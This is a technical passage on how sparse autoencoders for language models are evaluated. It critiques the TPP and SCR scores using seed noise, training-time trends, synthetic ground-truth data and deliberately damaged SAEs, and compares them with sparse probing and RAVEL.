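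Density may or may not have caused the high score, but a constructed example shows how it could. Suppose the evaluation ablates 50 random latents, each with a dot product of 0.06 with the nurse probe's weight vector. Their mean activation is 3.2 on nurses and 3.0 on others, so each has an attribution score of 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012. The ranking has no minimum score, so these latents are still selected if no others score higher.

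Ablating all 50 latents lowers the nurse probe's output by 9.6 on nurses and by 9.0 on everyone else. If the outputs were 4 and −4 before, they are now −5.6 and −13. The probe classifies every text as "not a nurse", and its accuracy falls to 0.5. But the gap between the groups has only shrunk from 8 to 7.4, so almost all the information separating them remains. Other probes may hardly change, because the latents' dot products with unrelated probe directions are small and vary in sign, so their effects largely cancel. The TPP score would then be near its ceiling, even though the ablated latents hold almost nothing specific to nurses.

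The example works because zero is an unusual value for these latents. A sparse latent is zero on most tokens, so zeroing it returns it to its normal value, whereas these latents average about 3 on every kind of text. Setting all 50 to their overall mean of 3.1 would shift the outputs by only 0.3 in either direction, which wouldn't change any classification. The disadvantage of mean-ablation is that it adds a little of the concept to texts that didn't contain it.

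Trained SAEs also scored better on TPP at an L0 above 400, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the mixing of concepts in very sparse SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) provide some support for this in *Sparse but Wrong*, where they report that SAEs mix correlated features when their L0 is too low, and that most commonly used SAEs have this problem. However, they also find that SAEs mix features when L0 is too high, so raising L0 should eventually stop helping. Sparse probing performs best at the L0 they estimate to be right, and in SAEBench it sometimes performs best at a moderate L0.

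A rival explanation is that ablating the same number of latents removes more from a denser SAE. In an SAE with 65,000 latents, the average latent fires on 0.06% of tokens at an L0 of 40 and on about 1% at an L0 of 640. Ablating the same number can therefore affect up to sixteen times as many tokens, although each activation may be smaller. This would also explain why SCR did not improve at high L0, since removing more doesn't by itself make the biased probe more accurate.

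The evidence doesn't settle the question. RAVEL scores also improved at high L0. Because RAVEL learns which latents to change instead of taking a fixed number, this result fits the mixing hypothesis better. The very dense SAE of Gupte and colleagues had a lower TPP score than the sparse original, so density alone doesn't guarantee a high score. Matching the size of the edits across SAEs with different L0 would be a more direct test. Another would be to score a random SAE with its thresholds tuned to a normal L0, which is one of Chanin's controls.

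Karvonen et al. (2024) used whether the score peaks at a single sparsity level as one of their sanity checks for a good metric, and called for more work on how TPP varies with L0. Until that work exists, a higher TPP score from a much denser SAE is weak evidence of better separation. SAEBench recommends comparing SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, which reduces the problem.

### When the concepts themselves overlap

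TPP assumes that each class has a small set of latents that can be ablated without affecting the other classes' probes. This is plausible for nurses and architects, but nurses and physicians both work in hospitals, treat patients and hold medical qualifications. If a model uses one "hospital" feature for both, an accurate SAE should have one latent for it. Ablating that latent to test the nurse class should damage both probes, and the damage to the physician probe would lower the SAE's TPP score.

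Suppose the classes are nurse, physician, architect and attorney. On nurses, a "hospital" latent and a "nursing" latent each add 3 to the nurse probe's output, and the probe's bias is −4, so the output is 2. The physician probe works the same way, with "hospital" and "doctoring" latents. On physicians, only the "hospital" latent adds to the nurse probe's output, which is 3 − 4 = −1, so the probe correctly classifies them as non-nurses.

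- With N = 1, the evaluation ablates "nursing", which accounts for 3 units of the gap between nurses and others. "Hospital" accounts for only 2, because it also fires on physicians, who are a third of the negatives. The nurse probe fails and the physician probe is unaffected.
- With N = 2, it also ablates "hospital". The physician probe's output on physicians falls from 2 to −1, so it fails as well.

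Suppose another SAE has split "hospital" into one latent for nurses' biographies and another for physicians'. With N = 2, ablating the latents for nurses disables the nurse probe and leaves the physician probe intact. TPP ranks this SAE higher, even though it describes the model less accurately by splitting one of the model's features in two. Feature splitting raises the score here, although spreading a concept over more latents than the budget covers lowers it.

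The best reply to this objection is that TPP requires only that the SAE hold what distinguishes nurses from physicians in separate latents, even if the two classes have much in common. The accurate SAE passes at N = 1. Training each probe against the other classes also encourages it to rely on distinguishing features. On this view, the failure at N = 2 comes from the budget and the selection rule.

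The reply works in principle, but it depends on the mix of classes. With five classes and balanced data, half the nurse probe's texts are about nurses and only an eighth are about physicians. If every medical biography mentions a hospital and no other biography does, 80% of the texts that mention one are about nurses. "Hospital" is therefore still strong evidence for "nurse" and useful to the probe.

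Adding more related classes can even reduce the problem. If all the classes are medical, a "hospital" latent fires equally on positives and negatives, so its attribution score is close to zero and the evaluation does not ablate it. Chanin's synthetic version of TPP resembles this case. It uses groups of four features that share a parent, which is active whenever any of the four is. Each of the four has its own direction by construction, so the assumption of separate latents is correct there. A partly overlapping set, such as two medical professions among several others, is harder to interpret.

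The 2024 paper used classes chosen to be related, but the professions in SAEBench include only one medical profession, dentist. The Amazon reviews contain a more obvious overlap, between electronics and cell phones. A latent for batteries or chargers could properly belong to both. Yet in the Hugging Face run at N = 20, the other probes lost only 0.021 on average on the reviews, compared with 0.320 on the professions. Obvious overlap between classes is therefore a poor guide to the average damage. The damage could still be concentrated in one pair, because the average covers 20 combinations of ablated class and other probe. A drop of 0.21 in each direction between electronics and cell phones would account for the entire 0.021 average.

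Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the human concepts they chose may not match what the model represents. A supervised reference, like the one SAEBench has for RAVEL, could reduce this uncertainty. On RAVEL, a method trained directly to separate the attributes scores 0.87, which gives some idea of how much separation is achievable. For TPP, a researcher could train an edit to disable the nurse probe while sparing the physician probe. If even that edit damaged the physician probe, it would be unreasonable to penalize an SAE for similar damage.

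## Whether the scores are repeatable and track known quality

In May 2026, Chanin published the audit that advised against using TPP and SCR. He scored the same SAE repeatedly, followed the scores of several SAEs through training, and compared the scores with the truth on artificial data whose features are known. Chanin himself co-wrote SAEBench and helped build its test for feature absorption.

### Five runs on one SAE

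An SAE evaluated twice should get the same score both times. Chanin ran each evaluation with five random seeds on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread comes from the evaluation itself, presumably from the texts it samples and the way its probes train. The table gives the mean, the standard deviation (SD) and the smallest difference between two single runs that counts as reliable under his rule:

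| N | TPP mean | SD | Smallest reliable difference | SCR mean | SD | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 0.349 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.157 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 0.364 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

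At N = 10, the smallest reliable TPP difference is larger than the score itself. A researcher could conclude from single runs that a second SAE is better only if it scored at least 0.064, more than two and a half times the first SAE's score, and that it is worse only if its score were negative.

The rule comes from a standard test. Let $\sigma$ be the true standard deviation of one SAE's score across seeds. The difference between two independent runs then has variance $2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ were known, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$ in only 5% of comparisons. But Chanin has only an estimate $s$ from five runs, which adds uncertainty. He therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

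$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

At N = 50 this gives 3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. For $R$ runs per SAE, Chanin's formula is

$$|\Delta|^*_R = t_{0.025,\,2R-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/R}.$$

He gives the result as roughly $1.6\,s$ for three runs and $1.0\,s$ for five, but the formula gives 2.776 × 0.816 ≈ 2.27 and 2.306 × 0.632 ≈ 1.46. If $\sigma$ were known, 1.6 would be right for three runs, but 1.0 would still be too low for five, which would give 1.24. For TPP at N = 50, the correct thresholds are about 0.048 with three runs and 0.031 with five, instead of 0.034 and 0.021. A researcher using the published multipliers would accept too many differences as real.

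The formula assumes that the two SAEs' runs are independent, but they often share texts and probes. If a particular set of texts and probes raises both SAEs' scores, that shared noise cancels when the scores are compared. With a correlation $r$ between the two SAEs' scores across seeds, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the threshold. Chanin ran two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer with the same five seeds, so $r$ could be estimated from the individual scores, but he reports only their means and standard deviations.

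The noise also depends heavily on the SAE. At N = 20, the standard deviation of TPP was 0.021 on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, 0.004 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.001 on one for GPT-2 small. Chanin writes that standard deviations differ by up to about a factor of two across his SAEs. That is true of SCR at N = 10, but for TPP at N = 20 the factor is more than ten. Each standard deviation is a rough estimate from five runs. Chanin calculates that the true value could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the gap. Thresholds from one SAE therefore don't carry over to another, and Chanin recommends recomputing them where precision matters.

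SCR does better on this test than TPP. Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs led by 30 to 40% on SCR. On a score of 0.263, a 30% lead is 0.079, more than twice the threshold at N = 20, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain it. The same relative lead on TPP would be 0.014, far below the threshold of 0.063.

### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin's next test assumes that a good score should rise while an SAE trains. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens. He scored checkpoints along the way and fitted a straight line to the scores from 100 million tokens onwards. These are the slopes for TPP, in score per billion tokens, where $k$ is the average number of active latents:

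| SAE | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, k = 50 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, k = 100 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, k = 50 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, k = 100 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

TPP rose at N = 10 and fell at N = 50 and above for all four SAEs. The slopes at N = 50 amount to a loss of 0.03 to 0.07 over 1.4 billion tokens, which is substantial given that the two Gemma Scope SAEs scored 0.09 and 0.14 at the same N. SCR also fell at N = 50 and above for all four SAEs. At N = 10 it fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

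In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that both scores rose on average throughout training, and they used this as evidence that the scores were valid. SAEBench had also reported that many scores reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that.

The studies looked at different stages of training. The 2024 checkpoints were at 0, 2, 20, 62 and 200 million tokens. TopK SAEs had reached 80% of their final TPP score by 20 million tokens and Standard SAEs by 62 million, so most of the rise came before 100 million tokens, where Chanin's slopes begin. A hypothetical score might rise from 0 to 0.12 at 50 million tokens and 0.13 at 100 million, then fall to 0.08 at 1.5 billion. A researcher who stopped at 200 million tokens would see a clear improvement, but a line fitted from 100 million tokens onwards would have a slope of about −0.036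 per billion tokens, which is typical of Chanin's results at N = 50.

The budgets differ too. SAEBench concentrates on N = 20, where three of Chanin's four slopes are slightly positive. At large N, his slopes show that an SAE trained on 100 million tokens tends to outscore the same SAE after 1.5 billion. Chanin writes that the decline at N = 500 implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but the slopes can't show this because he left the untrained checkpoint out of the analysis.

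A TPP score that falls with longer training is a problem only if the SAE improved in the meantime. The training loss improves, but it also rewards feature absorption and splitting, which make a concept harder to remove with a fixed number of latents. If longer training led to more of both, the falling TPP score could be correct. But scores for sparse probing, RAVEL (its main score) and automated interpretation kept rising for all four SAEs. In automated interpretation, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when it fires. These scores don't measure removal by zero-ablation, so they don't rule out that the falling TPP score is correct.

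Chanin plots only the difference between the two terms of TPP, so the plot doesn't show whether completeness or selectivity declined. He also trained each of the four SAEs only once, but they agree at N = 50 and above, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ much less than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs do. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differ only in the number of nested dictionary sizes sampled at each training step. He trained each variant with three random seeds for 300 million tokens. He then split the variance of each score into the shares due to differences between variants, between training seeds of the same variant, and between checkpoints of a single training run.

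| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Sparse probing, SAE Probes version, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Sparse probing, original version, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

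SAEBench later added the SAE Probes version of sparse probing, which uses 113 classification tasks instead of the original five datasets. In Chanin's simulations with pure noise, the variant share exceeded 0.05 about 21% of the time, 0.10 about 2% of the time, and 0.20 almost never. TPP at N = 20 is therefore no better than noise on this test, and SCR at N = 20 carries at most a weak signal. The original version of sparse probing with one latent does as badly as TPP.

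SCR and TPP would need different remedies for their variability. At N = 20, SCR varies little between checkpoints of one run but a lot between SAEs trained by the same recipe. A researcher would therefore need to train each variant several times, since repeating the evaluation would not help much. TPP mostly varies from one checkpoint to the next, which could be evaluation noise or real change in the SAE. Evaluating each checkpoint several times would distinguish the two.

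Chanin also points out that at N = 10, for both scores, the top-scoring variant was different for each of the three training seeds. As he acknowledges, this would happen 38% of the time if the top variant for each seed were random, so it adds little evidence. It is also unknown whether the four variants differ in quality. If they are about equally good, a sound score should not separate them.

### Artificial data with known features

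Only artificial data can show whether a higher score means a better SAE. For this purpose Chanin used a generator of artificial activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, had built to test SAE types. Its standard model has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To produce one activation, the generator takes these steps:

1. It draws a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. Common features have a low threshold and rare ones a high threshold.
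2. It draws a strength for each active feature.
3. It applies a hierarchy. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees in which every parent has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds the results, together with a constant vector.

About 34 features are active at a time. The SAE sees only the finished activations, but the researcher knows every direction and can check which ones the SAE found. The ground-truth match does this by pairing latents with features one to one, so that the decoder vectors and the true directions agree as closely as possible overall:

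$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{\min(L, M)} \sum_{(j,\,i)\ \text{paired}} |d_j \cdot f_i|$$

Here $L$ is the number of latents, $M$ is the number of features, $d_j$ is a decoder vector and $f_i$ is a true direction. All vectors have length one. For example, an SAE with three latents whose decoder vectors have dot products of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.52 with their paired true directions has a match of 0.80. Two latents that point towards the same feature can't both be paired with it, so duplicates lower the match.

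Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this model, five types at seven levels of L0. Each has 4,096 latents, far fewer than there are features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real SAEs are also too small to represent every feature of a language model. Chanin treats the first 4,096 features, which are generally more common, as the ones the SAEs learn.

His version of TPP uses the groups of four sibling features described earlier, thirty from the features he assumes the SAEs learn and thirty from the rest. In his SCR, the intended and misleading attributes each consist of one or two features from different trees. For each evaluation, he calculated the Spearman correlation between the scores and the ground-truth match. The correlation is 1 if both rank the SAEs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

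| Evaluation | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, features assumed learned | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, features assumed not learned | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At Chanin's standard budget of N = 10, TPP has no detectable relation to how well the SAEs recovered the features. With 35 SAEs, the uncertainty range for the correlation is roughly −0.36 to +0.31 if the SAEs count as independent, which rules out a close relation. TPP tracks recovery better at larger budgets, but at those budgets it fell during training. TPP does not pass both tests at any budget that Chanin used in both.

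SCR tracks the match well at N = 10, but the relationship reverses at large N. Ablating 500 latents removes an eighth of each of these dictionaries but less than 1% of an SAE with 65,000 latents, so the reversal at N = 500 is weak evidence of how SCR behaves on large SAEs. A plausible cause is that the many surplus latents ablated include some that hold the intended attribute. Losing one such latent may remove the attribute completely from a good SAE, while a poor SAE that spreads the attribute over several latents would keep part of it. Even at N = 10, the SAE with perfect latents scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

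SCR also depends on the batch size used to train the probe. On one set of tasks at N = 10, SCR's correlation with the match was 0.79 at the usual batch size of 16 but 0.54 at 64. Both correlations include the perfect SAE and three deliberately degraded ones.

The features that the SAEs are assumed not to learn serve as a negative control. Chanin argues that a sound score shouldn't depend on these features, and that TPP's higher correlation on them suggests it responds to mixtures of features. But features are assigned to this group by how common they are, without checking what each SAE learned. An SAE that captures the common features well may also respond more cleanly to related rare ones. Sparse probing fails the same control on two of Chanin's three other artificial models, with correlations of +0.67 and +0.73 for single features assumed not to be learned.

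A second measure of quality is whether each latent fires on the right activations. Chanin measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a latent fires on most activations containing its feature and on few others. TPP's correlation with F1 is −0.69 at N = 10 and −0.49 at N = 500. In four of the five SAE types, F1 falls steadily as L0 rises, so a score that rises with L0 would be negatively correlated with F1. TPP was higher for high-L0 SAEs on real language models, so this could account for much of the result. Computing the correlation separately at each L0 would remove this effect, but Chanin pooled all seven levels.

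The artificial model assumes, as SAEs do, that every feature is a fixed direction, which may not hold in real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the model as a lower bound, since an SAE type that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This argument applies less clearly to scores than to SAEs, because a score could fail on artificial features for reasons that don't arise in text.

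The case against the scores is also partly circular. As evidence that their model is realistic, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that Matryoshka SAEs recover its features best despite poor reconstruction, which matches the success of Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench. TPP and SCR contributed to that success, so they helped support the model that Chanin then used as evidence against them. The agreement also suggests that TPP and SCR can identify a much better type of SAE, even if they can't rank similar ones.

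### Three other artificial models

Chanin repeated the test on three modified models, in which features fire half as often, fire one and a half times as often, or vary more in strength. At N = 10, TPP's correlation with the ground-truth match was +0.65, +0.77 and +0.75 respectively for features the SAEs are assumed to learn, and between −0.03 and +0.18 for the others. A sound score should produce this pattern, which at first suggests that the original model was the exception.

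However, these correlations cover nine SAEs per model, of which only five are trained. Of the other four, one has perfect latents, two have random weights and one has a shuffled decoder. If TPP put the perfect SAE first and the two random ones last, as the ground truth does, and ordered the other six at random, the expected correlation would already be about 0.7. The results are therefore good evidence that TPP can distinguish extreme cases, but not that it can rank trained SAEs. On the original model, adding the same four SAEs to the 35 trained ones raised the correlation only from −0.03 to +0.18.

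The small panels also weaken one of Chanin's arguments against SCR. Among the five trained SAEs of each modified model, SCR's correlation with the match was +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10. He thinks this range is too wide to come from chance variation in the tasks. But the choice of SAEs also adds variation, and the correlation between unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. A moderate true correlation could easily produce all three values. The reversal on the original model at large N is much stronger evidence because it rests on 35 SAEs.

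### SAEs damaged on purpose

On a real language model, nobody knows how good an SAE is, but a researcher can make one worse and check whether the score falls. Chanin did this with the Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 latents, which has an L0 of about 125. In one copy he shuffled the decoder, so that the latents fire as before but add the wrong directions. In another he replaced the weights with random ones and tuned the threshold to keep L0 the same. He ran each evaluation three times on a reduced set of data:

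| Evaluation | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |
| Sparse probing, original version | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, SAE Probes version | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.881 ± 0.000 | 0.745 ± 0.003 |
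| Automated interpretation | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |

TPP and SCR fall to about zero when the decoder is shuffled, as they should, because they depend on the decoder vectors as well as the latents' activations. Automated interpretation and both versions of sparse probing use only the activations, which shuffling doesn't change, so their scores are the same for the broken SAE as for the intact one.

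The ground-truth match, Chanin's main measure, has a similar weakness. If the latents only swap decoder vectors, as "shuffled" suggests, the set of vectors stays the same and so does the match. The broken SAE would then score as high as the original on the match but poorly on TPP and SCR.

Chanin describes the falls as well outside the noise, which is true of SCR but doubtful for TPP. If the ± values are standard deviations, the TPP difference would need to be about 0.048 by his formula for three runs, and it is 0.042. The TPP scores probably do differ, since both damaged SAEs average close to zero, but TPP at N = 10 is so noisy that it barely separates a working SAE from a broken one.

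In the earlier 2024 experiments, a very dense random SAE scored well on TPP. The random SAE here, with L0 held at a normal level, has no such advantage, which supports the view that density had caused it. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2024 experiments ablated up to 50 latents and this one ablates 10.

### The comparison with sparse probing

Chanin considers the SAE Probes version of sparse probing the most reliable of the evaluations he tested. With five latents on the large Gemma Scope SAE, its mean accuracy was 0.800, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across seeds. He also tested sparse probing on the artificial data, using 92 tasks of his own. For single features the SAEs are assumed to learn, accuracy had a correlation with the ground-truth match of +0.70 with one latent, +0.76 with four and +0.49 with sixteen. With sixteen latents, nearly all the trained SAEs had an accuracy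 above 0.99 although their match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the test was too easy to distinguish them.

Chanin compared how well the evaluations distinguish SAEs by dividing the spread in scores between the four SAEs from his long training runs by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints. A ratio of 1 means the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations.

| Score | Ratio |
|---|---|
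| Squared reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| Sparse probing, SAE Probes version | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Sparse probing, original version | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| SCR, N = 50 to 500 | 1.5 |
| TPP, N = 50 and 100 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1 to 1.6 |

By this measure, SCR at small budgets distinguishes the four SAEs about as well as the original version of sparse probing, so the figures don't support treating every setting of SCR as noise. The ratio doesn't show which SAE is better, though, because a stable difference can still favor the worse SAE.

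Sparse probing can't replace TPP and SCR, since it tests detection, not removal, but they might improve by borrowing from its SAE Probes version. Chanin attributes that version's reliability largely to its 113 tasks and to choosing the probes' penalty by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out data. TPP and SCR each use two datasets and a fixed penalty. Adding datasets would be easy, at least for TPP, and should reduce the noise, but it wouldn't by itself stop the scores from falling during training or reversing at large N.

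The audit's training tests use only one layer of one language model, so the decline might not occur elsewhere. Its artificial tests report TPP mainly at N = 10, 100 and 500, not at SAEBench's usual N = 20. The case against TPP is strongest for small differences between similar SAEs, where noise alone is enough to rule it out. The case against SCR depends much more on the budget.

The website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists Chanin's audit, including its advice against using either score, and shows no replies. Version 0.6.0 of the SAE Bench package, released before the audit, includes TPP, SCR and both versions of sparse probing, according to its PyPI page.

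## What a change in a probe shows about the model

A high TPP score means that ablating the "nurse" latents made the nurse probe fail while the other probes kept working. To conclude that the SAE has isolated "nurse" in the model, a researcher must also assume that the probe detects something the model represents, that the model uses what the probe detects, and that the tested concepts are typical of the rest. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the score is high.

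### What the probe reads

A probe learns whatever separates the labelled texts, which may be simpler than the concept it is named after. A "nurse" probe, for example, may mostly detect words such as "hospital" and "RN". Karvonen and colleagues compared probes on Pythia-1B with probes on a copy of the model with random weights. Accuracy was 94% on the trained model and 84% on the copy. The copy had learned nothing, so its probes must have relied on information already present in the words. That information could account for 34 of the 44 points by which the trained model's probes exceeded the 50% expected by chance.

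A probe trained to recognize nurses' biographies may detect something other than the model's own concept of a nurse. This matters less for ranking SAEs than for interpreting their scores. All SAEs for one model are tested with the same probes, and a good SAE still has to represent the typical content of these biographies in a few separate latents. But a high score shows only that the SAE isolates what distinguishes these texts.

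A probe can also fail when the model still represents the concept, because TPP tests only the probe trained before the ablation. Suppose a model marks nurses with 3 units along a "job title" direction and 3 units along a "workplace" direction, and both are 0 for everyone else. A probe with weights (1, 0) and bias −1.5 uses only the job title. Ablating a job-title latent lowers the probe's output on nurses from 1.5 to −1.5, so it misses every nurse, but a new probe with weights (0, 1) and the same bias would still find them all. The L1 penalty on the probe's weights doesn't prevent this. For the same separation between nurses and everyone else, the penalty is no larger when the probe uses one direction than when it splits the weight between two, and it is smaller if the direction it uses has a slightly stronger signal.

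Training a new probe after each ablation would expose such cases. But this test would be harsh, because the reconstruction error stays in the activation and the new probe could detect the concept there.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

TPP edits stored activations and applies the probes to them without running the model's remaining layers. Replacing every layer after layer 12 would therefore leave all the TPP scores at layer 12 unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) describe the probe as a classification head on the model. Ablation causes that head to fail, so "causal isolation" is accurate for the model with the head attached, but the head's failure doesn't show that ablation would change what the model writes.

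Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied a closely related gap. Researchers often find latents by how their activations vary with some behaviour, then ablate or steer those latents to change the behaviour. This can fail. In one of the paper's examples, an activation stores the same number twice, and the model's output depends only on the second copy. A regression on the first copy predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising that copy by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it has no effect.

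Guo and colleagues prove more generally that data on ordinary texts can't determine the effect of moving the activation in a direction in which it never varies across those texts, unless one restricts how the model may respond. A researcher with access to the model can instead compute the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each entry of the activation.

Guo and colleagues tested four models, with one SAE at one layer of each, on eleven tasks such as naming a country's language, giving antonyms and adding numbers. For each selected latent, they measured the activation at the prompt's last token along the latent's decoder vector, and fitted a linear probe to predict the log-probability of the correct answer from this one number. They compared the change in log-probability that the probe implied for zero-ablating the latent with a gradient estimate, and compared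 both with the actual effect of the ablation.

| Model | Latent-task pairs | Pairs the probe misses | Mean error of probe | Mean error of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 37% | 0.329 | 0.026 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 30% | 0.216 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 29% | 0.196 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 4% | 0.308 | 0.009 |

The third column gives the share of pairs where the probe implies almost no change but the gradient estimate is not negligible. Almost none of the latents in these pairs ever fire on the last token, which is the only one the probe reads. The errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

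For a further 11 to 24% of pairs, the probe and the gradient estimate had opposite signs. Where the signs agreed, the probe implied a change larger than the gradient estimate by a median factor of 7.5 to 11, depending on the model. The gradient estimate is a reasonable reference, even though it doesn't come from real ablations, because it predicted the sign of the real effect in 91 to 97% of cases. The probe predicted the sign correctly in only 17 to 35% of cases, although this count treats a prediction of no change as wrong.

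The factor can't be used to correct TPP scores. TPP ablates the latents and measures how the probe's accuracy changes, rather than extrapolating from a regression. Its probes also classify a labelled concept from the whole activation vector, whereas those of Guo and colleagues predict the model's answer from a single number.

Unread positions probably don't affect TPP much either, since its probes most likely read an average over all tokens. When Guo and colleagues averaged over positions, their probes missed at most 2% of the edits. Even then, the gradient estimate was typically only 6 to 30% of the change the probe implied, and the two had opposite signs for 16 to 54% of pairs.

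In another experiment relevant to how TPP chooses latents, they selected up to ten latents per task, either by the size of the probe's coefficient or by the gradient estimate, and ablated them on new prompts. Ablating the sets chosen by coefficient changed the answer's log-probability by at most 0.03 standard deviations on average in any model, compared with 0.31 to 2.17 for the sets chosen by gradient. This is partly because latents with large coefficients seem to have fired rarely. TPP's attribution score includes mean activation, so it would rank such latents lower, and the gap would probably be smaller with TPP's selection.

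A direction that predicts a label or an answer may not affect the model's later layers. For TPP, a researcher could check this directly by ablating the "nurse" latents and having the model complete a sentence about the person's job.

Testing the activations alone still makes sense. An SAE is trained to describe one layer, so a good one should separate a concept even if later layers never use it. TPP can therefore compare SAEs as descriptions of a layer, but a high score is weak evidence that editing the latents will control the model's behaviour.

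### Tests that read the model's output

RAVEL tests that kind of control. Huang, Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and the name stands for "Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models". In SAEBench, it works as follows:

1. The evaluation selects facts that the model completes correctly, such as the country Paris is in and the language its people speak.
2. The SAE encodes the token "Paris" in one prompt and "Tokyo" in another.
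3. A learned mask picks some latents and copies their values from "Tokyo" to "Paris".
4. The SAE decodes the result, which replaces the original activation, and the model completes the prompt.

An edit that targets the country should make the model answer "Japan" without also changing the language to Japanese.

Karvonen and colleagues test three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel Prize winners (country of birth, field and gender). They keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model predicts best. Huang and colleagues had chosen the latents with a linear probe, which SAEBench replaces with the learned mask.

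For RAVEL, SAEBench also leaves out the reconstruction error, which TPP adds back. A poor reconstruction can therefore lower the RAVEL score by disturbing the model's answers, even if the latents separate the attributes well. But including the error often lowered the score by about 0.02.

RAVEL measures the model's answer, so it does not have to assume that the model uses the information a probe detects. However, it lacks the strict test of completeness that zero-ablation provides, and its mask needs labelled examples to find a set of latents that works.

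Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL as well as on TPP and SCR, which is some evidence that SAEs that separate concepts better, as measured with probes, also give better control over the model's output. However, this agreement across types of SAE didn't hold within Chanin's long training runs, where RAVEL scores rose while TPP scores at N = 50 and above fell.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, added a comparison between SAEs and supervised dictionaries. They used a task for which researchers had already worked out much of GPT-2 small's mechanism. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". They built the dictionaries with directions for properties the mechanism was known to use, such as the name of the person who receives the object.

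A supervised dictionary of this kind helps explain a low score. If it can change the recipient's name cleanly and the SAE can't, the problem is the SAE or the choice of latents. If both fail, the model may not store the name in a form that any linear dictionary could separate. However, building a supervised dictionary requires detailed knowledge of the task, as Karvonen and colleagues note. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how Gemma-2-2B represents professions.

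### Whether a few concepts stand for the rest

In SAEBench, TPP uses ten classes. At N = 20, it ablates at most 200 latents across all of them, or 0.3% of an SAE with 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their supervised tests cover only a fraction of each SAE's latents, and that the small number of concepts makes some results noisy.

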